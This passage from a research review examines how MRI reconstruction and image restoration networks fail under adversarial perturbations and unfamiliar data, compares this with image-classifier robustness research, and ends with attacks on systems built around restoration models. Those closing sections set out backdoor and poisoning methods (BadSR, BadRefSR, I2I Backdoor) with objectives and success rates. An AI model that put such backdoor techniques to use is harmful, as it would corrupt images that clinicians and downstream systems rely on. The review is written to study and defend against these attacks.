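where x* is the true image and H computes its wavelet coefficients. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction problem with z added to the measurements, and the last rewards images that are far from the truth. They then discarded x and ran the ordinary reconstruction on the perturbed measurements to see how much damage z did.

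Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. Those designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the wavelet method, as Antun and colleagues would have predicted. But those designed for the wavelet method damaged its output considerably and had only a mild effect on the U-Net. Replacing wavelets with two other common systems of building blocks made little difference.

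Both sets of results can therefore be right. Suppose one method responds most strongly when the measurements change in direction u, and another when they change in direction v. An attack on the first method finds u. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so moving along u produces almost no movement along v. The second method therefore looks stable, but testing it requires an attack designed for it.

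Perturbations designed for one method sometimes affect another. Genzel and colleagues found that perturbations designed for ItNet made TV produce the same false ellipses, but those designed for TV did not transfer to the networks. They infer that the attack on ItNet had put real ellipse-like features into the measurements, which a faithful method should reproduce.

### Guarantees and failed searches

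*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) says that researchers still have not reached a consensus. It sees a contradiction between the vulnerability of classical methods and the claim by Genzel and colleagues that TV is provably robust. The two are compatible, because the proof covers only suitably sparse images and guarantees only that the error is at most some constant times the noise. Genzel and colleagues also tested TV on one-dimensional signals made of flat steps, which it recovers exactly when there is no noise. Attacks of 1%, 2% and 4% caused errors of 3.4%, 6.6% and 12.3%, a little over three times the noise, so TV was mathematically stable but still sensitive to attack.

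No bound on the worst-case error is available for most trained networks, and a search for attacks cannot supply one. The search stops at a local peak in the error, and a higher peak may exist elsewhere. It can therefore prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but it may also miss one. In the tests by Darestani and colleagues, ConvDecoder seemed slightly more robust than the U-Net and the wavelet method, and VarNet slightly less. They decline to rank the methods on this basis because the search may have come closer to the worst case for some than for others.

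The conclusion that networks are at least as robust as TV has the same problem. It may be wrong if the search was too weak against the networks, though a search that was too weak only against TV would not undermine it. Genzel and colleagues point out that their search did reveal that the ItNet trained without noise was not robust, which makes a serious failure of the search less likely but does not rule one out.

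Buğday and colleagues attacked a U-Net and VarNet with a more specific aim: to insert a short white line in the centre of the scan and leave the rest unchanged. To see how much each network magnified the change, they measured the PSNR, in decibels, between the altered and original scans before and after reconstruction.

| Network | Scan | Before reconstruction | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
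| U-Net | knee | 50.35 | 28.48 |
| U-Net | brain | 61.72 | 26.00 |
| VarNet | knee | 50.69 | 31.70 |
| VarNet | brain | 60.10 | 41.72 |

On brain scans, the U-Net's output changed so much that the line alone can hardly explain it. VarNet's output changed far less. Buğday and colleagues report that standard quality scores could not distinguish reconstructions with a false line from sound ones, which makes such errors harder to detect automatically.

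Their conclusion that ordinary noise can easily cause hallucinations is too strong. They optimised every perturbation, and Genzel and colleagues found random noise of the same size much less harmful than optimised perturbations. They also did not attack an untrained method, so their experiment shows that trained networks are vulnerable but not that classical methods are safer.

### Unfamiliar scanners and body parts

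An MRI scanner is a closed system and, as Darestani and colleagues acknowledge, typically has no adversary. They study attacks to examine the worst case, since faulty coils or a moving patient can also disturb the measurements. A more common problem is that hospitals apply a method to scans unlike those its developers used.

In the first test, methods trained or tuned on fastMRI knees reconstructed 18 knee scans from another collection, with slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. Quality was measured with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM fell by similar amounts for all four methods. The thinner slices also contain more noise and may be harder to reconstruct, so this result does not show that unfamiliarity caused equal losses.

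Their second test separates these causes. To measure the distribution-shift gap directly, they ran each method on the same 100 brain images twice, once trained or tuned on brain images and once on knee images. They also ran the reverse comparison on knee images. Again, all methods lost similar amounts of performance, and the best method usually remained the best.

This is surprising, because the wavelet method learns nothing about anatomy. But it has settings, such as the weight λ on sparsity, and Darestani and colleagues had tuned these on one body part. Although the losses are equal, the wavelet method's may be easier to fix, because an engineer can correct the settings with a few new images, and possibly with a single accelerated scan, whereas a network may need a large new training set.

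Methods with similar scores can also make different errors. When trained on knees, VarNet and the U-Net left false patterns from the skipped measurements in some brain images. The wavelet method left these patterns even with matching settings, and ConvDecoder was more stable. Darestani and colleagues had also adjusted the resolution of the unfamiliar knee scans before giving them to VarNet. Without this correction, VarNet was especially sensitive to the change, so the finding of similar losses holds only after an engineer has corrected one of the differences.

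A third test used the 100 hardest of 995 fastMRI knee images, chosen by a fifth network. All four methods did worse on these by about the same amount. The hard images had more of their content in high frequencies, which an accelerated scan mostly skips, so missing information explains much of the difficulty. A few of the reference images were also noisy.

### Small details

A method can score well on average and still miss a small injury. In one example from the 2019 fastMRI competition, every network failed to show a small tear in a knee's meniscus. Darestani and colleagues therefore placed a bright 3 × 3 pixel square at each position in an image and measured how well each method recovered it. VarNet and the wavelet method both did worse in dark regions, so this weakness is not specific to trained methods.

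On 22 knee images with real abnormalities, VarNet had the lowest error within the affected area, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and the wavelet method. The order was the same for overall image quality, which is direct evidence against the idea that networks gain accuracy by sacrificing small details. But the sample is small, and a lower average error does not guarantee that a radiologist will see every tear.

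### More varied training data and diffusion models

In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) tested whether networks need examples of disease to reconstruct it. They trained some networks on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities and others on the same images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. Both groups recovered abnormal areas about equally well, even those covering less than 1% of the image. At fourfold acceleration, the measurements evidently contained enough information about these features. The training images without abnormalities were also varied, coming from several scanners and types of scan.

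They then trained networks on 13 datasets with 413,000 image slices and tested them on four others. These networks did much better on unfamiliar data than networks trained on fastMRI alone, and just as well on fastMRI itself. VarNet almost closed the distribution-shift gap in one case, but a gap often remained. Training on wide mixtures of damage lowers super-resolution networks' scores by up to about 1 dB, while training on varied scans doesn't seem to hurt MRI networks. Training for longer sometimes hurt performance on unfamiliar data, though. In one experiment, a U-Net trained on brain scans got steadily worse on knee scans after 15 passes through the data, while its scores on brain scans kept rising slowly.

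Lin, Krainovic and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI With Data Filtering* that selecting training data can be more efficient than simply adding more. They selected about 40,000 slices from a varied set of 120,000, choosing those most similar to a set of validation scans. On average over 48 test sets, a VarNet trained on this selection matched one trained on 360,000 unselected slices. The gains from selection were modest, and larger on familiar kinds of scan than on unfamiliar ones. Adding more data of the required kind helped much more. The results also held for diffusion-based reconstruction.

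Diffusion models usually learn what images look like and use the measurements only during reconstruction. *Conditional Denoising Diffusion Model-Based Robust MR Image Reconstruction from Highly Undersampled Data* (2025) attributes a significant gain in robustness to this kind of data consistency. The strongest evidence for such methods comes from *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026), which reports a test on an unfamiliar body part and scan type. Its diffusion-type model beat TV by about 2 dB on brain scans and also beat two end-to-end networks, including a VarNet. So an untrained method is not always the safest choice for unfamiliar scans.

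Diffusion models still depend on their training data. *Resolution-Robust 3D MRI Reconstruction with 2D Diffusion Priors* (2024) shows that a change in resolution can seriously affect them, and that training on varied resolutions helps more than interpolation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (2025) says that diffusion models also need careful tuning. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to use incomplete measurements alone to estimate how unfamiliar a set of scans is. This could warn a hospital before it relies on the images.

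*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Glaszner and Zach, 2025) found that the smallest diffusion model tested was almost as accurate as a large one on familiar scans and much more robust on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar scans, models trained on ordinary photographs even outperformed those trained on medical images. These studies test accidental shifts, so they do not settle how diffusion models respond to deliberate attacks.

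### From scans to photographs

MRI engineers know the measurement process A quite accurately, so a method can calculate which measurements its image would have produced, compare them with the recorded ones and correct the difference. A blind restoration model for photographs cannot do this because A is unknown. The MRI results may therefore overstate how well restoration would work on photographs. Even in MRI, this check cannot correct details in the null space, and after an attack it pulls the image towards the altered measurements.

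The finding that trained and untrained methods have similar losses may not hold for photographs either. In the comparison by Darestani and colleagues, mainly the scans changed, while the acceleration stayed the same. With photographs, the damage often changes too, and a super-resolution network trained on the wrong blur lost almost 10 dB. The closest equivalent in MRI and CT is a test by Antun and colleagues, in which several networks got worse when given more measurements.

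Untrained methods also differ in how well they withstand attacks. Bicubic interpolation withstood an attack designed for it, but it isn't meant to recover lost detail. Wavelet reconstruction is meant to, and it proved vulnerable once someone designed an attack for it.

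## How the findings compare with research on image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "toucan", while a restoration model returns another picture. Researchers have tested far more classifiers than restoration models on unfamiliar and altered pictures. Most of the main classifier studies date from 2019 to 2021, so their scores describe older networks. Restoration researchers have still borrowed methods and explanations from them, though the methods apply to restoration better than the explanations do.

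### New pictures and damaged pictures

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for about a decade researchers compared classifiers on the same test pictures from it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs that people had uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and at least ten paid online workers judged whether each one showed its category. On the resulting 10,000 pictures, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, and the scores closely followed a straight line:

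new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

These pictures were undamaged and correctly labelled, and the loss of accuracy depended on which of them went into the test. When Recht and colleagues used the pictures that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, but it was 11.8 points lower when they matched the original set's selection rates.

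Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested damaged pictures. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. To allow for the fact that some damage is harder to cope with, they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates over the five strengths) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

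Averaging this over all 15 kinds and multiplying by 100 gives 100 for AlexNet and 76.7 for ResNet-50, a later network. But ResNet-50 was also much better on undamaged pictures, with an error rate of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each network's error on undamaged pictures, the improvement disappeared, because damage raised both networks' error rates by about the same amount.

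They advised against training on the types of damage used in the test, partly because earlier work had found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a classifier for others. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with motion blur in restoration networks.

### Whether familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones

The straight line makes it possible to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined the effective robustness of a model f as

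ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on familiar pictures, acc₂ is its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and β gives the value of acc₂ that the line predicts. For example, the line found by Recht and colleagues predicts that a classifier with 76% on the old test set will score 64.2% on the new one. If it scores 67%, its effective robustness is 2.8 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which used a method meant to make them robust. On unmodified but unfamiliar photographs, most of these methods gave no effective robustness. Training on much larger and more varied collections was the main exception, though the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Varied training data also helped MRI networks, apparently by more.

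*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several other collections. It plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy) instead of accuracy, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, because this stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the lines straighter. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores on unfamiliar images that a straight line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small photographs in ten categories.

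| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | re-collected test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | satellite pictures, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the pictures | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

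Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data, but not off it. The clearest exception was a test on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that the models that score best on familiar data do worst on unfamiliar data.

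Darestani and colleagues found a similar linear relation in MRI reconstruction, between scores on familiar and unfamiliar scans across trained and untrained methods. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) cites this result alongside the classifier results and derives conditions under which a linear estimator must show such a relation.

Restoration also has exceptions to the linear relation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Glaszner and Zach's smallest diffusion model did much better on unfamiliar scans than its familiar scores would suggest, so model size did move it off the line. One of Lin and Heckel's networks kept improving on brain scans while getting worse on knees, the reversed relation that Sanyal and colleagues describe. In the rain experiments, more training backgrounds improved PSNR on unfamiliar rain but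 made the removal of the rain worse, so the result depends on which score is used. The super-resolution tests by Liu and colleagues mostly varied the training damage rather than the model, so they provide little evidence about whether a line exists for photographs. An engineer choosing between MRI methods can use familiar scores as a rough guide, but has less reason to trust them for photographs with unknown damage.

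Recht and colleagues suggest one way in which a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill s, and that the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct label for a picture of difficulty t is Φ(s − t), the accuracy on the whole set is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

and Φ⁻¹(accuracy) rises in a straight line with s on every test set. Scores on any two sets then also lie on a line. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration.

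Which inputs are hard seems to depend less on the model in MRI reconstruction than in image classification. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled wrongly. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but that above ResNet-50's level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Most of the difficulty was therefore specific to networks like ResNet-50. Darestani and colleagues chose their 100 hardest knee scans in a similar way, but all four methods lost about the same amount of image quality on them.

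### Shortcuts and fragile features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that many failures of deep learning share one underlying cause. The network learns a shortcut, a rule that works on its training data but isn't the one its designers intended. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise boats by the water around them and then miss a boat on a trailer.

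Hu and colleagues describe their rain-removal result as shortcut learning, and they add to the idea by showing that changing the backgrounds changed which rule the networks learned. But shortcut learning does not explain every failure on unfamiliar inputs. A network that oversharpens an unblurred picture because it was trained only on blur 2 has still learned what its designers intended.

For attacks, the best-known explanation is that of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as a function g that turns a picture x into a number, and write the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of

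y · g(x)

is clearly above zero, which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed each picture in the most harmful permitted way. Suppose that a faint texture makes certain pixels 2 brightness levels lighter in every picture of a dog and 2 levels darker in every picture of a cat. This feature predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can reverse it without any visible change. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using it all the same.

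Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such features by altering each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier mislabelled it, then recording the wrong label as correct. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary test pictures with correct labels, so the tiny changes must have contained information useful for recognising real cats. In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that was also fairly resistant to attack.

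Later work disputes how much fragile features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are generally useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of network parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that other causes were possible, citing examples constructed without any fragile features.

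Restoration networks, like image classifiers, probably rely on fragile features. Faint differences between neighbouring pixels help an upscaling network infer the texture of a surface, and an attacker can change them by altering the input only slightly. This would explain why the more accurate of the three networks trained by Gottschling and colleagues were less stable, and perhaps why GAN training, which rewards sharp texture, strengthened most attacks. Researchers could test this directly by training a new restoration network on altered inputs paired with the attacker's target images, then checking whether it can restore ordinary pictures.

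However, fragile features in the training data cannot explain why attacks on wavelet reconstruction work, because that method learns no features from data. Its weakness must come from the restoration problem or from the sparsity assumption. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an attack designed for one classifier often works on another because both have learned the same fragile features. Attacks on denoising networks transferred almost perfectly, which fits this explanation, but attacks designed for one upscaling network, RCAN, hardly affected another, CARN, so they may be closer to adversarial bugs.

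### The case for a common cause

If failure on unfamiliar inputs and weakness to attack had the same cause, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the case for classifiers. They start with a linear classifier, which divides the space of all pictures with a flat boundary. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture, where the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest mislabelled one is

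d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. An attacker therefore needs a change less than one twentieth as long as the noise. This is because nearly all random directions in thousands of dimensions run almost parallel to the boundary, so noise can cross the boundary even 1% of the time only if the boundary is very close.

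Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and searched for the nearest mislabelled picture. Most results were close to the formula's values. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of noisy pictures is mislabelled, the median distance from a noisy picture to an error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A classifier that makes errors in random noise must therefore have errors close to typical noisy pictures.

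As expected from this link, adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data, also reduced errors on noisy images, and training on noisy images gave moderate protection against attacks. Several published defences that had failed against attacks did not help with noise either.

Pictures can be unfamiliar in ways other than noise. The next table shows how training with Gaussian noise changed an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on other kinds of damage, averaged over five strengths of damage.

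| Damage | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Blur like frosted glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Blur from poor focus | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Adversarial training had the same drawback, cutting accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10 pictures with the strongest contrast damage. Ford and colleagues report these results themselves, and they say the common cause applies only to noise and some related kinds of damage. Miller and colleagues also found that ordinary Gaussian noise produced one of the weakest relations between scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it is a poor stand-in for unfamiliar inputs in general.

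### The case against it

Recht and colleagues tested one attack-resistant classifier on their re-collected CIFAR-10 pictures. It fell almost exactly on the same line as the others, so its resistance to attack gave it no advantage on new photographs. Taori and colleagues found the same with many more models. Among models that were not ordinary ImageNet classifiers, effective robustness on the new ImageNet pictures had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial damage.

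There are exceptions. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, where the task was to keep the right label from one frame to the next. But adversarial training had lowered their general accuracy so much that they still scored an average of 8.5 points below the same networks without it. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained classifier did gain 5.7 points in actual accuracy.

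Miller and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a difference. In their model, a shift moves all pictures in one direction, and only the part of this movement perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary affects the classifier. If the direction is random, that part is typically about 1/55 of the whole movement in 3,072 dimensions, the same as for random noise. An attacker who knows the classifier can direct the whole movement perpendicular to the boundary. Two classifiers that respond alike to accidental shifts can therefore respond very differently to attacks.

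Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide the most useful evidence for reconciling the two sides. They used an artificial classification task with a known true boundary between the classes and almost unlimited training data. Ordinary errors lay mostly near the true boundary, on pictures that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. But when they allowed only attacks that produced pictures the task itself could have generated, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Evidently, most of the attacks had worked by moving a picture to where the training data did not determine the network's response, and the rest had exploited pictures that were close to ambiguous.

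Restoration seems to have both kinds of weakness. The attack that turned a woman into a baby exploited the network's training, while the attack on speed limits in badly blurred pictures also exploited real ambiguity in the input.

Dependence on training data therefore partly explains failures under both accidental shifts and attacks, but a remedy for one may not help with the other, because they lead to different unfamiliar inputs. In restoration, the two failures can be opposites. A network that leaves unfamiliar rain in a picture changes its input too little, while under attack the output of the upscaling network EDSR changed about 66 times as much as its input. Making EDSR less sensitive would not help remove rain. The two failures are more closely related in the network that oversharpened unblurred pictures, because sharpening magnifies small differences, which an attacker can exploit.

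### Where the comparison breaks down

Darestani and colleagues note that researchers attribute successful attacks on classifiers to pictures lying close to a learned decision boundary. A restoration model has no such boundary, and its output can change a little with every small change to the input. The success of an attack is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how large an error counts as failure.

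This also weakens the link between noise and attacks. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error exactly. Now suppose that a linear upscaling method takes 3,072 input values and magnifies changes 66-fold in one direction but preserves their length in all others. It magnifies random noise by a root-mean-square factor of

√( (66² + 3071) / 3072 ) ≈ 1.6

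A second method that magnifies changes 1.6-fold in every direction gives the same result in this noise test, but an attack on it achieves only 1.6-fold magnification instead of 66-fold. A modest response to noise is therefore weak evidence that a restoration model resists attacks. For example, random noise hardly affected the reference-based upscaling model DATSR, but an attack badly degraded it.

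A classifier's label is usually right or wrong, and people can supply the correct one. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people do about equally well on the old and new ImageNet pictures, so the classifiers' errors on the new ones are not due to missing information. People can't provide the same check for image restoration, because they can't supply the pixels missing from a thumbnail, and several restored images may be equally acceptable. Researchers therefore have to train a second model on data like the unfamiliar inputs to find out how much of the loss in quality was avoidable.

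Miller and colleagues ran a comparable test on classifiers, using networks trained on ImageNet, without any training on CIFAR-10, to classify both the original and the re-collected CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy still fell on the new pictures, but by less than it did for networks trained on CIFAR-10. So part of the usual drop came from the training data, and part from the new pictures being harder for the networks.

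Errors are also harder to notice in restoration than in classification. Anyone looking at a photograph of a space shuttle can see that the label "submarine" is wrong. Someone with only a restored face or scan usually has no original to compare it with, and an invented detail can look like any other part of the picture.

Classifiers also give each label a score, and a low score can be a rough warning that the label may be wrong. In one example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled a noisy picture of a space shuttle with 99% confidence. After JPEG compression, which barely changed how the picture looked, the classifier labelled it "submarine" with 52% confidence. A typical restoration model returns pixel values without a confidence score.

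Researchers can add a warning of this kind. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) describes a test on CT reconstruction with a model trained only on handwritten zeros. The researchers reconstructed each image repeatedly from different random sets of angles and measured how much the results varied. Reconstructions of other digits varied more than those of zeros, especially when there were few angles and the model had to fill in more of the image. The test was small and used simple images. The method also needs several different sets of measurements of the same object, which a scanner can provide but a single photograph can't.

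## Attacks on systems that contain a restoration model

In many systems, the restored image goes straight to another program. For example, a traffic camera's software may enlarge a small picture of a vehicle and pass the result to a classifier. The classifier is called a downstream model because it takes the restored image as its input. Someone who wants the classifier to give a wrong answer can attack it through the restoration model, and the restored image may still look fine to a person.

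An attacker's options depend on which part of the system they can change. In the table, a trigger is a pattern in the input that switches on a hidden behaviour.

| What the attacker can change | Work before the system is in use | Work at the time of the attack | Results on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none needed | alters the picture | normal |
| Training data | plants altered examples | adds a trigger to the picture | nearly normal |
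| Model file, with a trigger | trains or alters the model | adds a trigger to the picture | nearly normal |
| Model file, without a trigger | trains or alters the model | none | wrong for one chosen kind of picture |

The evidence comes from experiments, which show what an attacker could do but not whether anyone has done it to a system in use.

### Altered inputs

Choi and colleagues mostly tried to spoil the restored picture itself. To mislead a classifier instead, the attacker treats the restoration model f and the classifier as one long calculation and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

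log p( f(y + δ) )  subject to  |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the attacker wants.

*When deep fool meets deep prior* (2018) is an early demonstration of attacks on super-resolution. The attacks change the style of the enlarged picture, the label a classifier gives it or the caption a captioning program produces for it. The perturbation takes effect through the upscaling and hardly affects other uses of the small image, so checking the small image with the same classifier might reveal nothing wrong.

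*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* reports results of such an attack on GFPGAN, a face restoration model. Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels and added noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels. GFPGAN enlarged them to 512 × 512 pixels, and a classifier labelled each face as male or female. The attack could change each input pixel by up to 16 levels to raise the classifier's probability of "female".

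The attack raised the share of faces labelled female from 63.3% to 72.2%. The share for the original photographs was 61.2%. At least 89 faces changed label, or about a quarter of the 367 labelled male without the attack. In the published examples, the attack added make-up and jewellery. Ohayon and colleagues counted the labels with a different classifier from the one they used to compute the attack, so the rise reflects real changes in how the faces looked. An attacker who knew the final classifier would probably succeed more often.

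A noisy 32 × 32 picture is compatible with many faces, so the altered output can be a reasonable restoration. A person who saw only the enlarged face would have no reason to suspect it.

Ohayon and colleagues also trained RRDB, an upscaling network, for pixel accuracy on the same damaged faces. It produces blurrier pictures than GFPGAN, and under attack the share labelled female fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, although the attack was meant to raise it. This fits their theorem that realism makes a deterministic model unstable. But RRDB's design is not robust in itself, because a version trained on cleanly shrunken photographs did badly in tests by Choi and colleagues with half this attack budget. The finding is also limited because the female share was measured with a separate classifier. The attack may have fooled the classifier it was computed on without visibly changing the face, which would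 be enough for a real attacker.

### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains the trigger. To plant one in a restoration model, an attacker takes some of the pairs in a training set, adds a trigger t to the degraded picture yⱼ, and replaces the matching clean picture with a target picture x*. An engineer who trains on this set then minimises

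(1/N) [ Σ ‖f(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖² + Σ ‖f(yⱼ + t) − x*‖² ]

where the first sum covers the untouched pairs and the second the poisoned ones. A large network can make both sums small, because the trigger tells the two kinds of input apart. The attacker does not need access to the engineer's computer or knowledge of the network's design. Ordinary training does the rest, since it rewards the network for reproducing whatever pictures the examples contain.

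An engineer might notice that hundreds of blurry street scenes are all paired with the same unrelated picture as their supposed original. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) therefore disguises the clean pictures too. It alters each one slightly so that another upscaling network's internal values for it move closer to those for the target picture. The altered pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.97 dB relative to the originals, which corresponds to a typical change of about 9 brightness levels per pixel. An earlier backdoor method that substituted the target picture itself had a ratio of 5.25 dB, or about 139 levels.

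The trigger was a faint perturbation that increases the error of an upscaling network. The attack poisoned the training pairs that would most strongly affect the network's parameters. Selecting pairs this way matters most when the attacker can poison only a few. For the upscaling model LIIF, it raised the attack's success rate from 50% to 68% with 5% of the data poisoned, and from 80% to 86% with 10%.

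With 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 81% to 90% of triggered pictures across five models and three test sets, and PSNR on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 0.19 dB. However, the output showed only some features of the target picture, and Guo and colleagues counted the backdoor as working if a classifier detected those features. The classifier was right only 92% of the time on its test data.

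The upscaled pictures were then passed to ordinary classifiers and object detectors. Triggered pictures led to wrong labels in 67% to 79% of cases and to detection errors in 62% to 70%. However, the trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, so some of these errors might have occurred without a backdoor. The results include no figures for triggered pictures upscaled by a clean model, which would test this.

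The backdoor lowered the classifiers' accuracy on pictures without the trigger by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points. This drop is easier to notice than a loss of 0.19 dB, so testing the whole system can reveal more than testing the restoration model alone.

The attack also depends on engineers using the attacker's small pictures. Many download only sharp photographs and make the small versions themselves, as Ledig and colleagues did for SRGAN. The attacker then controls only the sharp photograph in each pair and would need a trigger that appears after shrinking.

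In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked reference-based upscaling models by putting the trigger only in the reference picture. Users look mainly at the enlarged result, so they may pay little attention to the reference. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training pairs and tried six triggers on two models. The table gives PSNR in decibels. The "normal" columns compare the output with the true picture when there is no trigger, and the "target" columns compare the output with the attacker's picture when the reference contains the trigger.

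| Trigger in the reference | MASA-SR, normal | MASA-SR, target | TTSR, normal | TTSR, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 25.85 | – | 25.65 | – |
| Photo filter | 25.02 | 30.76 | 23.71 | 13.06 |
| Slight warping | 24.81 | 29.96 | 23.77 | 14.80 |
| Faint reflection | 24.54 | 28.20 | 23.87 | 16.30 |
| Faint cartoon overlay | 24.74 | 27.76 | 23.09 | 13.35 |
| White square in a corner | 24.69 | 22.40 | 23.91 | 13.35 |
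| Colour shift | 23.28 | 9.35 | 23.96 | 13.00 |

MASA-SR reproduced the attacker's picture well with four of the triggers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the colour shift may have failed because MASA-SR's training already includes random colour changes. None of the triggers really worked on TTSR. A score of 13 dB means a typical error of 57 brightness levels, and the structural similarity to the target was mostly around 0.1. TTSR also degraded least when Dai and Jiang perturbed reference pictures.

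The backdoored models lost between 0.8 and 2.6 dB on these untriggered pictures, although *BadRefSR* describes the backdoor as leaving normal performance intact. One trigger cut MASA-SR's score on comics from 29.10 to 15.38 dB. An engineer who compared the model with its published scores would probably notice a loss of that size.

### Tampered model files

Many engineers download a trained restoration model instead of training one. Whoever supplies the model controls the whole training process and can plant a backdoor more precisely than someone who can only poison its training data.

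Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, planted a backdoor in five network designs. They computed one trigger, which changed each pixel by at most 15 brightness levels and pushed a network's output towards an unrelated target picture even before backdoor training. They then trained the network on restoration and on the backdoor together. When the two goals required opposing parameter changes, they removed the part of the backdoor's change that would have harmed restoration. The resulting denoising networks turned triggered inputs into almost exact copies of the target, with a structural similarity above 0.99. On ordinary noisy pictures, the similarity between the networks' outputs and the originals fell by at most about 0.01, and it rose slightly for two of the five networks.

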